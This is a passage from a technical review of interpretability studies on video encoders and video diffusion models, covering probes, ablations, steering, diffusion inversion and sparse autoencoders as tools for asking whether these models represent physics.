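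The primate visual system has a similar sequence, in which an early area called V1 responds to motion at specific locations and a later area called MT pools these responses over space. The ICML version emphasizes this parallel more and calls the representations "brain-like". The resemblance is in the order of the steps, which doesn't show that the brain and the network compute motion in the same way.

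Probes for direction can also easily succeed for the wrong reason. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) compared V-JEPA with SigLIP, an encoder trained on still images and captions. A linear probe identified the direction of motion 97.4% of the time on SigLIP and 98.8% on V-JEPA, but the object's starting position was enough to give the answer in those clips. The gap was much wider for telling whether a clip ran forwards or backwards, where SigLIP reached 65.3% and V-JEPA 80.8%.

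Joseph and colleagues drew the starting positions from the same square for every direction, so the first frame of their clips doesn't show where the ball is going, but later frames might. At the top speed of 7 metres per second, the ball travels about 4.7 metres, more than the 4-metre width of the starting square, so a good deal about the direction of the fastest balls can be inferred from their final position alone. The transfer from one half of the picture to the other is better evidence than the averaged score, because it is harder to explain by a link between position and direction.

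They also tried CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos in which several objects move and collide. The direction of each object became more readable at the same depth. But even at their best, the probes accounted for well under half of the variation in direction, whereas they were nearly perfect on the single ball. It is therefore much less clear how the network represents direction when a scene contains many objects.

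### Is the zone about physics?

Joseph and colleagues checked whether performance on other tasks also jumped a third of the way through the encoder. If it had jumped on every task, the zone would only show that deeper layers are more useful. They found a similar jump for detecting whether a video's frames had been shuffled, but none for counting objects in CLEVRER videos, classifying still images from ImageNet or recognising everyday actions in Something-Something-v2.

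The shuffling result suggests that the "physics emergence zone" may handle more than physics, since detecting that frames are out of order doesn't require knowledge of solidity or permanence. Joseph and colleagues themselves link the zone to coherence across space and time. IntPhys can't easily separate sensitivity to this coherence from knowledge of physics, because its possible and impossible clips consist of the same frames in different combinations. A network might do well on it by detecting breaks in a video's continuity while encoding rather little about objects.

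Punzo and colleagues ran a related check on IntPhys 2 by shuffling the frames of the test clips. With an attention-based probe, V-JEPA 2's score fell by 23.5 percentage points, while the newer V-JEPA 2.1's score did not fall. V-JEPA 2.1's score did fall by 45 points when each clip was replaced by one repeated frame, so it needed several different frames but apparently not their order. Some success on this benchmark must therefore come from cues other than how events unfold.

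Joseph and colleagues studied attention to find out what the zone does. Each layer has attention heads, which pass information between patches. In most layers, the heads draw on patches about equally far away, but the zone has both long-range heads and heads that draw on patches close by in space and time. The researchers then blocked attention to nearby patches in these layers only and rescaled the remaining attention. They measured distance in patches across the picture and in steps of two frames through time.

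| Attention blocked in the zone | Direction ($R^2$) | IntPhys (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Up to 3 patches away | 0.95 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Up to 1 time step away | 0.94 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Up to 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Blocking attention to both nearby space and nearby time almost eliminates the direction readout but barely changes image classification. Blocking only one at the same strength leaves the direction readout at 0.94 or above. The network seems to have two routes to the same information, so testing only one restriction would have led an experimenter to conclude that local attention hardly matters.

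Joseph and colleagues take the table as evidence that direction and plausibility share a mechanism in the zone, but the results support this only loosely. Blocking three time steps brings IntPhys down to chance but leaves direction at 0.83, while the combined condition destroys direction and leaves IntPhys well above chance. Both abilities depend on attention to nearby patches in these layers, but not on the same parts of it. The table also compares tasks with the blocking confined to the zone, so it doesn't show how much harm the same blocking would do a few layers later.

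### Forty clocks showing the same time

Within the zone, Joseph and colleagues examined single units and modelled each one's activation as

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\cos}\cos\theta + \beta_{\sin}\sin\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the direction of motion. A unit that fits this formula has a preferred direction, at which it is most active, and its activity falls off smoothly on both sides. By layer 8 most units in the parts of the layer they studied fitted well, and their preferred directions covered the full 360°. In layer 0 the tuning was sporadic. Together the units form a ring: as the ball's direction turns through a full circle, the pattern of activity travels around a closed loop and returns to where it began. There was no such ring for speed.

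When the researchers changed only the part of the activations that lay in the plane of the ring, the decoded direction hardly changed. They concluded that the network represents direction in many more than two dimensions and set out to count them.

The method is to probe, remove and repeat. Let $X$ be the table of activations, with one row per clip. Train a linear probe for direction, find the axes $Q$ that it reads, and subtract everything that lies along them:

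$$X \;\to\; X - XQQ^{\top}.$$

Removing those axes makes the probe useless, so Joseph and colleagues trained another on what remained, removed its axes too, and continued until new probes did little better than chance. One round would be enough if direction occupied a single plane. They needed about 20 rounds for plausibility at the emergence zone and 40 to 50 for direction, rising to as many as 80 near the output. For direction, the scores followed a sawtooth pattern over successive rounds, which they take as a sign that the axes come in sine and cosine pairs.

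These counts are rough. Layer 8 gave 68 probes for direction with a stricter stopping rule, and 25 in an experiment with a smaller training set. A probe trained on a few hundred clips also finds its axes only approximately. Removing them can leave a trace that the next probe picks up, which would inflate the count. Still, this error alone is unlikely to produce dozens of rounds if direction is encoded in a single plane.

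Next, they tried to change the direction. They combined the axes of all the probes, calculated the coordinates at which every probe would output the target angle, and put those coordinates into the activations, leaving everything else unchanged. The average error was more than 80° when they steered along one probe's axes and below 0.5° when they steered along all of them.

A stricter version of the test used a fresh probe, trained only on clips that were not used to find the axes. All test clips had the same target of 90°, and before steering, the probe's reading was 82.9° away from it on average. Steering with one to five of the original probes left the error above 50°. Steering with 20 reduced it to 11.9°, and the reading moved away from the ball's true direction as it approached the target. This is consistent with direction being encoded redundantly across many axes, so that changing only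 a few has little effect on a probe that combines them.

The experiment tested the edit with another probe at the same layer, so it shows that one can change a linear readout of direction. It doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 would then predict a ball moving the other way, which would require running the predictor on the edited activations. This also makes the comparison with language models uneven. According to the ICML abstract, the edit takes "orders of magnitude" more dimensions than steering a language model. But researchers usually judge language model steering by the text the model then writes, and they often aim to switch a behaviour such as refusal on or off, which is less demanding than setting an angle anywhere on a circle. A later test on VideoMAE, described below, used a single vector and a different measure of success.

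### The case against an internal physics engine

Joseph and colleagues argue that the encoders don't contain the compact, reusable variables of a physics engine. They base this on the number of dimensions and on a comparison between the axes that encode direction or speed and the axes that encode plausibility. If the network computed plausibility from the motion variables, they reasoned, the two sets of axes should overlap.

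They measured this with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with many dimensions. An angle of 0° means the spaces share a direction, and if all the angles are 90°, the spaces are perpendicular. The average angles between the motion axes and the plausibility axes ran from about 69° to 83°.

The 69° angle at layer 8 is about what chance predicts. A random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space captures, on average, a share $k/d$ of any other direction. At layer 8 the direction axes span 136 of the 1,024 dimensions, so chance predicts an overlap of 13.3%, and the measured overlap was 12.9%. In the last four layers the average angle drops to about 52°, but the direction axes there span 400 dimensions, so the overlap of 39% is again what chance predicts.

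So the readouts overlap no more than expected by chance. The February version concluded that this ruled out reuse of the motion variables, but that doesn't follow. Suppose one coordinate of a network holds the speed of the ball behind the screen. A later layer uses it to work out when the ball should come out, compares this with the video, and writes "possible" or "impossible" into a previously empty coordinate. The two coordinates are at 90° to each other, even though the verdict depends on the speed. A physics engine similarly stores an object's velocity in one place and a collision flag in another. A direct test would erase speed or direction from an early layer and check whether the verdict in a later layer becomes less accurate. The attention experiment comes closest, but it removes a communication channel rather than a variable.

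The number of dimensions has a similar problem, because a ring represents a single quantity however many units take part in it. As the previous section showed, a network can recode its state without changing any prediction, and a nonlinear recoding can spread one angle over dozens of axes. The count measures how much a linear edit has to change. This matters to an engineer who wants to look up the direction or overwrite it, because nothing in V-JEPA 2 corresponds to the velocity field in a game engine's memory. But the experiments support only the claim that there is no compact variable a linear probe can isolate, which is weaker than the claim that there is no variable. The ICML abstract is a little closer to the weaker claim. It says the findings "argue against" compact state variables, whereas the February version said they suggest that the models do not use factorised representations.

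Even a clean readout of a physical quantity wouldn't prove that a network had learned physics. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) tested this on small joint-embedding models of moving fluids. The main model was trained to predict its own representation of later frames. Probes recovered three physical quantities better from this model than from an untrained network, but they did as well or better on two control models that were never trained on real fluid motion. One control was trained on single frames with no information about time, and the other on the same starting conditions evolving under random, invented dynamics. The main model failed all three preregistered criteria. The networks were small and the kind of data was different, so the result doesn't directly carry over to V-JEPA 2, but Joseph and colleagues' probe results would be more convincing with a control of this kind.

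Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that their motion clips show a toy ball and that they did not study contact, force or long interactions. They also note that other researchers could control physical phenomena with low-dimensional edits in a transformer trained on simulations of physical equations. They conclude that the training data and objective may determine whether compact variables form. Because their results come from encoders, they leave open which of the many axes for direction the predictor uses when it forecasts, if it uses them at all.

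## What has been found inside video diffusion models?

A video encoder takes a clip as input, so researchers can run it on an IntPhys clip and record the activations in every layer. A video diffusion model starts from noise and produces a clip, so it normally has activations only for clips it generates. A camera recording of a ball rolling behind a screen was not produced by denoising, so it has no such activations to probe.

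Esmati and colleagues got around this by running generators backwards, from a finished clip to the noise that would have produced it. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) used a simpler method, adding random noise to finished clips and passing the result through the network once. Both groups found that the activations contain some information about whether a clip is physically plausible, but they disagree about how much.

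### Running a generator backwards

With a deterministic sampler, each noise sample leads to exactly one video. Let $Z_t$ be the partly denoised video, where $t$ is the $\tau$ of the first section and runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished video). With very small steps, the sampling rule given there becomes

$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = v(Z, t),$$

where $v$ is the trained network's estimate of the direction from noise to video. A sampler step of length $h$ adds $h\,v(Z_t, t)$ to $Z_t$ to give $Z_{t+h}$. Undoing the step exactly means subtracting the same amount, but computing it requires $Z_t$, which is the unknown. One can solve for it by repeated guessing, at the cost of many network runs per step. Esmati and colleagues instead evaluated the velocity at the end of the step, which is known:

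$$Z_t \approx Z_{t+h} - h\,v(Z_{t+h}, t+h).$$

Suppose, for example, that $Z$ is a single number, $v(Z,t) = Z$ and $h = 0.1$. The sampler goes from 1 to 1.1, and the approximate backward step goes from 1.1 to 0.99 instead of 1, an error of 0.01. Esmati and colleagues prove that the accumulated error shrinks in proportion to $h$, so their bound is about five times larger with 20 steps than with 100.

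They applied this to three generators, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B (the suffix gives the size in billions of parameters). In each, a variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the clip and a transformer does the denoising. The researchers compressed clips from IntPhys and InfLevel, ran the denoising backwards in 100 steps, and recorded the output of every transformer block (layer) along the way. They averaged each output over all patches and trained a separate linear probe for each block and noise level, holding out 40% of the clips for testing.

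Running the recovered noise forwards to see whether the original video comes back is a weak check on an inversion, because a good reconstruction doesn't show that the states in between are right. With 20 backward steps, WAN reconstructed the video with only mild loss of quality, but probe accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.57, close to chance. With 40 steps, most of the accuracy returned, and a more accurate integration method recovered part of it even with 20.

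The inversion also leaves out classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the influence of the text prompt at every step. Most people use it when generating videos. Tang and colleagues generated theirs with a guidance scale of 6, whereas Esmati and colleagues inverted clips at a scale of 1, which means no amplification. The history they recovered therefore belongs to a slightly different process from the one that normally generates videos.

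### Are generators easier to read than encoders?

Esmati and colleagues found that probes predict plausibility more accurately from the generators than from the encoders. Averaged over both benchmarks, probes on WAN classified 81.27% of clips correctly, compared with 71.36% for the large V-JEPA 2. All three generators scored higher than all four encoders. The probes judged clips individually rather than in pairs.

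However, each figure is an average over all the blocks of a network, with the generators measured halfway through denoising. Averaging lowers V-JEPA 2's score because its early layers are close to chance. Suppose the first eight of its 24 layers score 50% and the other 16 score 90%. The average is then 77%, although anyone using the network would pick a layer that scores 90%. WAN's best block reached 88.90%, within the 85% to 95% that Joseph and colleagues found on IntPhys in the physics emergence zone. The two studies used different test splits, and only Esmati and colleagues used InfLevel, so these peaks aren't directly comparable. But they don't support the claim that WAN represents plausibility better than V-JEPA 2. The averages show that plausibility is readable across more of WAN's depth.

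The lead also disappears on IntPhys 2, a harder test, where every generator and encoder scored between roughly 55% and 68%. The generators were slightly ahead on solidity, and the encoders were ahead on whether objects keep their properties. Including InfLevel in the average is also questionable, because it bans training probes.

Esmati and colleagues also trained probes on the VAE's compressed video, before the transformer had processed it. These probes scored 50%, and they conclude that the transformer itself constructs the physical signal. But on IntPhys, a linear probe on the compressed video could hardly have done better. Suppose the probe's score for a clip in a matched object-permanence set is the sum of a number for its beginning ($b_1$ or $b_2$) and a number for its ending ($e_1$ or $e_2$). The two possible clips score $b_1 + e_1$ and $b_2 + e_2$, and the two impossible ones score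 $b_1 + e_2$ and $b_2 + e_1$. Both pairs have the same total, so no choice of weights can score both possible clips higher than both impossible ones.

This argument holds as long as the VAE compresses the beginning and the end of a clip separately. The VAE's decoder can rebuild the whole clip, so the information is in its latents, but a weighted sum can't extract it. The transformer combines early and late frames nonlinearly. An untrained transformer does too, so it would be a useful control, but Esmati and colleagues don't report one.

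Esmati and colleagues also tested whether the generators represent more than a yes-or-no judgement, using simulated clips of a thrown ball from *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). Probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly from all three generators ($R^2$ of at least 0.99). For its initial velocity, $R^2$ was 0.88 on WAN and about 0.99 on the other two. WAN has the narrowest blocks and was the best of the three on plausibility. Esmati and colleagues suggest that a narrow network has to drop fine detail and keep the broad course of events. This is only a guess, because there are just three generators and they differ in many other ways.

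As with the encoders, these readouts concern motion the network has already received as input, not motion it would generate from the first few frames.

### The easiest blocks to read are not the most sensitive

A probe finds the blocks in which information is readable, but the generator may depend more on others. To find out, Esmati and colleagues corrupted one block at a time while the model generated a video. They added random noise at half the typical spread of the block's own activations,

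$$\tilde{h} = h + 0.5\,\sigma(h)\,\epsilon,$$

at every denoising step, and started from the same initial noise as an uncorrupted video. For WAN they did this on 180 plausible scenes. They then ran each new video backwards through the model and used the trained probes to measure how much less plausible it had become.

| Model | Number of blocks | Easiest block to read | Blocks most sensitive to corruption |
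|---|---|---|---|
| WAN-1.3B | 30 | 22 | 0 to 8, with a peak around 3 to 5 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 30 | 21 | The first few |
| LTX-2B | 28 | 17 | Early and late ones |

In all three models, plausibility was easiest to read in the middle or later blocks, but corruption did the most damage in the early blocks, and in LTX also near the end. Esmati and colleagues suggest that the network establishes physical structure early and passes it on, but that a weighted sum can read this structure only later. The most readable block might therefore be the wrong place to edit when trying to control the physics of a generated video.

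Another possible explanation is that early corruption does more damage of every kind, because noise in block 3 passes through 26 further blocks, each of which can amplify it, while noise in block 22 passes through only seven. The measurement can't rule this out. It relies on a probe trained on clean benchmark clips, and that probe may also give a low score to a video that is garbled in ways unrelated to physics. Measuring the picture quality of the same videos, or using a corruption that leaves appearance intact, would help to separate the two explanations.

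### Plausibility in a generator's own videos

Tang and colleagues used messier videos than those in IntPhys. The videos came from several text-to-video generators, and people had rated them for physical common sense. The researchers added noise to the videos at three levels, passed them through CogVideoX-2B and trained linear probes on the activations of five blocks.

Tang and colleagues report their results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen plausible video gets a higher score than a randomly chosen implausible one, so chance is 0.5. The best AUC was 0.638, from block 10 at the highest of the three noise levels. This was about 0.1 higher than the AUC for the compressed video alone. The probes could easily have used the identity of a video's generator as a shortcut, since the activations cluster strongly by source. When probes were trained and tested on one generator's videos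 at a time, the AUC ranged from 0.534 to 0.712. Probes trained on one generator and tested on another averaged only 0.538. Visual quality was another possible shortcut, but removing the component of the activations that tracked an automatic quality score left the AUC nearly unchanged.

So the signal exists in these videos, but it is weak and much of it is specific to one generator. Esmati and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and their own to how the noise was added. Adding random noise puts a clip on a path that may lead to a different video, while inversion finds the path that leads back to the same clip. This is an advantage of inversion, especially when noise dominates. But diffusion models are trained on noisy versions of real clips, so Tang and colleagues were giving the model a familiar kind of input. The two studies also differ in their videos, labels and measures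 of success, and human ratings of varied generated clips are harder to predict than the labels of matched synthetic ones.

Tang and colleagues then trained a small network, called a verifier, to predict plausibility from a generator's activations, using rated videos from the same generator. On held-out videos, its AUC was between 0.657 and 0.684 for the three generators they tried. In the main test, the generator started four videos from different noise samples, and the verifier discarded two after 20 of the 50 denoising steps and a third after 30.

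With CogVideoX-2B, this scored 0.515 on PhyGenBench, a set of 160 prompts about physical phenomena. It matched the score for finishing all four videos and letting the verifier choose one, and took 37% less time. Discarding videos at random scored 0.490, so the verifier added only 0.025. The paper also lists 0.370 for the unmodified generator, a result published by the benchmark's creators. The paper attributes most of the improvement over that figure to drawing several samples, but a random pick from four samples is on average no better than a single sample. Differences in how the two groups generated or scored the videos are a more likely cause.

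On the larger CogVideoX-5B, selection barely raised the score, from 0.363 to 0.365. The score rose to 0.496 when Tang and colleagues also nudged the partly denoised video in the direction that raised the verifier's output. On Wan 2.1-14B, selection raised the score from 0.569 to 0.612, and nudging didn't raise it further. AI models did much of the scoring, so small differences mean little.

### Copying the nearest familiar case

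If generators contain information about physics, they may have learned laws that hold everywhere or only regularities of their training data. Researchers can't easily test which with a large commercial generator, because its training data is too vast and too poorly documented to determine what would be new to it. Kang and colleagues therefore trained their own diffusion models from scratch on two-dimensional simulations, in which they controlled every speed and size.

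In the simplest task, a ball moved at constant speed. The model received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. For speeds and sizes within the training range, the large model trained on 3 million videos had a velocity error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 from measuring speed in a perfect video. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427. More training data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

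Kang and colleagues describe the pattern in these errors as case-based generalisation, meaning that the model imitates the nearest training example instead of applying a rule. In one experiment, the training videos contained only slow and fast balls. When the first frames showed a ball at a medium speed, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards a speed from training. In another, the model had trained only on fast balls, moving in both directions. Given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes generated a ball that turned around, perhaps because the closest training video showed a ball moving left.

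They also tested which features determine the nearest example. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it the first frames of a blue ball. In the generated video, the ball turned into a square. Across 1,400 such tests, the models always kept the colour and changed the shape. Similar comparisons showed that colour was the most likely to stay fixed, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

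The models handled some kinds of novelty better. When the gap in training speeds was narrower, they interpolated correctly. Kang and colleagues also used a more complex simulation of falling and colliding objects to test combinations of objects that were absent from training. Human judges found 67% of the videos abnormal when the model had trained on six combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. More varied training data thus made up for much of the models' failure to generalize. The models had fewer than 500 million parameters and were trained only on simple shapes, so the exact failures may not carry over to large generators trained on real video. But the experiments show that a diffusion model can be almost perfect within its training range without having learned a rule that extends beyond it.

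### How a model can encode physics and still break it

Esmati and colleagues argue that video generators encode physical plausibility even when the videos they produce violate it. The researchers mostly probed activations from benchmark clips, and they cite others, including Kang and colleagues, as evidence of the violations. Tang and colleagues' verifiers provide more direct evidence, because the same generator made the videos and supplied the activations. An AUC below 0.7 means the activations only partly distinguish the generator's good videos from its bad ones.

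These findings are compatible because recognising a violation and avoiding one are different tasks. A probe on a finished clip can use all its frames to compare the object that went behind the screen with the one that came out, whereas a generator has to produce both from noise at the same time.

The sampler doesn't use a plausibility score. It only follows $v$, which may depend very little on the difference in activations that a probe detects. Tang and colleagues' nudging shows that an outside program can use such a signal to improve one generator's videos, which suggests that ordinary sampling makes poor use of it.

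Nearest-case copying suggests that a probe could also be separating possible from impossible clips by how common they are. Impossible clips are unusual, since balls in real footage don't vanish, so a network that had learned only which sequences are common would still respond differently to the two kinds. The same network would generate sound physics in familiar situations and fail in new ones, as Kang and colleagues' models did. To test this, one could probe their models when the first frames show a ball moving at a speed absent from the training data. If the probe can read the true speed while the generated ball drifts to a familiar one, the model represents the correct speed but doesn't use it to generate the motion. If the probe reads the familiar speed, the error is already in the representation.

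### Settling on an outcome early

Another explanation is about timing. In *Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026), video generators had to solve mazes in which a character walks to a goal without stepping on obstacles. The researchers followed the character's route through the denoising steps. A half-denoised video is too noisy to view, but the network's current velocity gives an estimate of the finished one:

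$$\hat{Z}_1 = Z_t + (1-t)\,v(Z_t, t).$$

They decoded this estimate into frames and measured where in the maze things moved. On 163 small mazes, the pattern of movement at step 5 of 40 was on average 93% similar to the final one, and by step 10 the two were nearly identical. The remaining steps mainly sharpened the picture.

Newman and colleagues also added fresh noise partway through generation and let the model finish again. The new route differed from the old one by at most 25% on their measure, compared with 68% for videos that started from different noise samples. The starting noise therefore fixes much of the route. Since bad routes are visible early, one can start many videos and finish only the promising ones. On average, this matched the accuracy of full sampling with less than a third of the network runs.

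Mazes suit this method because the camera and scenery stay fixed, but other work supports the same conclusion. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) describes early estimates in which several possible paths appear at once and the weaker ones fade over later steps. For still images, *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) found that small generators determine whether a picture shows a vehicle or an animal at about twice the noise level at which they determine which animal it is.

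In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues looked for the components responsible for physics violations. They mostly analysed one prompt, a basketball that falls onto a wooden floor and bounces, on the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. They began with cross-attention, the part of each block through which words in the prompt influence the video. At the first of 50 denoising steps, attention to the word "basketball" was scattered over the frames. By step 3 there were several candidate positions for the ball, and by about step 5 most had merged into a single path.

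A map of a single head's attention can show the ball's path clearly even when the head does not help determine that path. Li and colleagues tested whether such heads control the path by setting the output of groups of heads to zero. The ball's motion collapsed when they removed a small group that both showed the path and had a large estimated effect on the network's output. The motion stayed largely intact when they removed another group that showed the path just as clearly but had little estimated effect. Attention maps alone are therefore a poor guide to what a generator is computing.

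To explain how one candidate wins, they examined self-attention, through which patches of the video draw on one another. Early on, no candidate has a stable advantage. Once the ball's position settles in a few frames, other frames attend to it and their own positions become consistent with it. Wan encodes the positions of patches with a scheme called RoPE, which in some heads weakens attention between patches that are far apart in the picture. A falling ball should be lower in the next frame, but the candidate closest to its present position gets more attention. If this advantage is too strong, the ball may freeze in mid-air or float, both errors that Wan makes.

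Li and colleagues attribute most of the model's physical failures to this mechanism. They report that weakening the effect of distance by different amounts at different denoising steps made the videos more physically plausible. This supports their account, although letting the model explore more positions could also help for other reasons. The account must also be incomplete, because a more flexible choice among candidates helps only if one of them is plausible and the network selects it.

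If the path is largely settled by step 5, a later plausibility check can reject a bad video but is unlikely to repair it. Tang and colleagues made their first selection after 20 steps, and avoided an earlier one because their verifier was unreliable at very high noise. They used different generators from Li and colleagues, so the step numbers don't correspond exactly, but an outcome may become hard to change before anyone can reliably judge it.

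The role of the middle blocks in the later steps is less clear. *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) compared activations across 50 denoising steps and found that blocks 10 to 25 computed nearly the same features from step to step. After some retraining, the generator could skip the middle blocks in all but the first five steps. In a further redesign, the first 25 blocks run only once per frame, and the last few do the denoising. Such a model would give researchers one main set of activations to examine per frame instead of dozens.

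Early settling causes another problem in models that generate a video and a robot's actions together. *CtrlWAM* (2026) reports, from a preliminary inspection, that the motion in the video stabilises while the estimate of the action is still changing. The finished video can then show the arm moving one way while the predicted action sends it another. *CtrlWAM* proposes keeping the video noisier than the action during training so that the video doesn't settle first. Without a correction like this, the video may mislead someone who checks it to see what the robot is about to do.

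## How far can probes, ablations and sparse dictionaries be trusted on video?

Probes and ablations can point to different parts of a network, as they did in the video generators, because probes measure what information is present and ablations measure what the output depends on. Neither method directly shows how the network computes its prediction.

### What a probe's score means

A high score shows that a probe of that kind can compute the quantity from the activations, but the network may never use it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built an extreme example using a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright. They gave a planner a model whose state was the true physical state, then added noise to the model's transitions. Probes still read the state perfectly ($R^2$ of 1), but the planner's reward fell.

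Making a quantity easier to read with a probe may not help much either. When the researchers gave an image-based LeWM the true velocities as an extra input on the same task, a velocity probe's error fell from about 10% to 1.3% of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets. But the reward rose only from 151 to 178, while a LeWM that received the full true state instead of images reached 757.

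A powerful probe may also do the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem with ELMo, an early language model, and probes that label each word as a noun, verb and so on. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word occurred. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They defined

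$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra capacity hardly improved the real score but made the probe much better at memorising. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

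Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer. Small differences in probe accuracy between the layers of a video encoder may be similarly misleading, though a jump from chance to 90% is harder to explain this way.

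Some researchers agree that probes need a baseline but dispute the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task, which therefore rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on a control task, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A probe can predict the random labels without finding them in the representation, because the representation encodes word identity, which determines the label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can transmit the labels given the representation, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of effort to reach its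 accuracy.

Control tasks need adapting for video, because clips don't recur as words do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task simply as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If every clip has its own random label, even a very powerful probe will score at chance on new clips. So if Punzo and colleagues shuffled labels clip by clip, their test could reveal leaks between training and test clips, but it wouldn't measure the probe's capacity. A closer equivalent to the control task for words would attach random labels to something that appears in both training and test clips, such as the seven starting positions in Joseph and colleagues' ball clips. Running the same probe on an untrained network is also useful, because it shows how much the probe can do without anything the network learned.

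Nonlinear probes don't always do much better than linear ones. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang probed two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. One was IRIS, a transformer that predicts discrete tokens, and the other was DIAMOND, a diffusion model. Linear probes could read object positions and game scores from both, and nonlinear probes were only marginally better. On Minimal Video Pairs, however, Punzo and colleagues' nonlinear probes scored almost twice as high as their linear ones.

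### Patches, small samples and rendered scenes

Many of the linear probes in the previous sections used activations averaged over all patches. A ball that covers four of V-JEPA 2's 196 patches at each moment contributes only 2% of that average. Averaging also hides which object a quantity belongs to. If direction is stored as a cosine, a ball rolling right (+1) and a ball rolling left (−1) average to zero. A probe that fails on averaged activations may therefore have failed because of the averaging.

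Labelled clips are also scarce. Joseph and colleagues' main set has only 392 clips, while each averaged vector has 1,024 numbers. With so few clips, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its score on held-out clips is informative. That score can also be imprecise. With 72 test clips, as in *Causal Physics Steering*, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and more if clips from the same scene tend to succeed or fail together. However, Hewitt and Liang found that a small training set raised selectivity for word classes, because learning a general rule took fewer examples than memorising random labels. On a harder grammatical task, it greatly reduced accuracy.

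Labels for speed or mass usually come from rendered scenes, because the simulator provides the true values. A probe can rely on regularities of the rendering, such as a fixed camera height that makes speed in pixels proportional to speed in metres. Tang and colleagues' plausibility probes lost most of their accuracy when moved from one generator's videos to another's, and a simulated floor and a real kitchen could easily differ more than the two generators did. Anyone planning to use a probe on a robot's camera should first test it on real clips with measured motion.

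### What an ablation's damage means

Researchers usually ablate an activation by setting it to zero or adding random noise. A related method, called activation patching, restores an activation instead. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, describe the procedure. Run the model on a clean input and store its activations. Then run it on a corrupted input, but overwrite one activation with its stored clean value. If $m$ is some measure of the output, the share of normal behaviour that comes back is

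$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A model might predict that a ball will roll 10 metres after a clean clip and 2 metres after a corrupted one. If restoring one activation brings the prediction to 6 metres, it recovers half of the 8-metre difference, so the share is 0.5. Challagundla and colleagues limit this share to between 0 and 1, which hides any case where the patch makes the prediction worse than the corruption did.

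Damage from zeroing or noise is harder to interpret, because the altered activations may be unlike anything the network normally produces. For example, if a unit's value always lies between 9 and 11 and a later layer uses only its difference from 10, setting the unit to zero makes that difference ten times larger than its normal maximum. The output may collapse even if the unit carried little useful information. Noise scaled to each unit's normal spread, such as Esmati and colleagues used, avoids the most extreme values. But if two units always have the same value, adding separate noise to each makes them differ, which may never happen on a real clip.

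If an ablation ruins a ball's motion, later layers need normal input from the ablated component, but the component may not compute motion. Replacing its activation with one from another real clip keeps the values realistic, but their combination with the network's other activations may still be new. It also helps to check that unrelated abilities survive, as Joseph and colleagues did with image classification when they blocked attention. An ablation that does no damage is weak evidence that the component is unused, because the network may have a second route to the same information, as it seemed to in their experiment.

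### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers have to choose in advance which quantity a probe will test for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to find recurring patterns in a model's activations without labels. It is based on the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so each unit contributes to several concepts, but only a few concepts are present at any one moment.

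Let $x$ be the activation vector of one patch. An encoder turns it into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original:

$$z = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets small or negative values to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one entry in the learned dictionary, often called a feature, and $z$ gives the amount of each entry needed to rebuild $x$. Training minimises

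$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises the total size of the numbers in $z$. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries active. The TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values.

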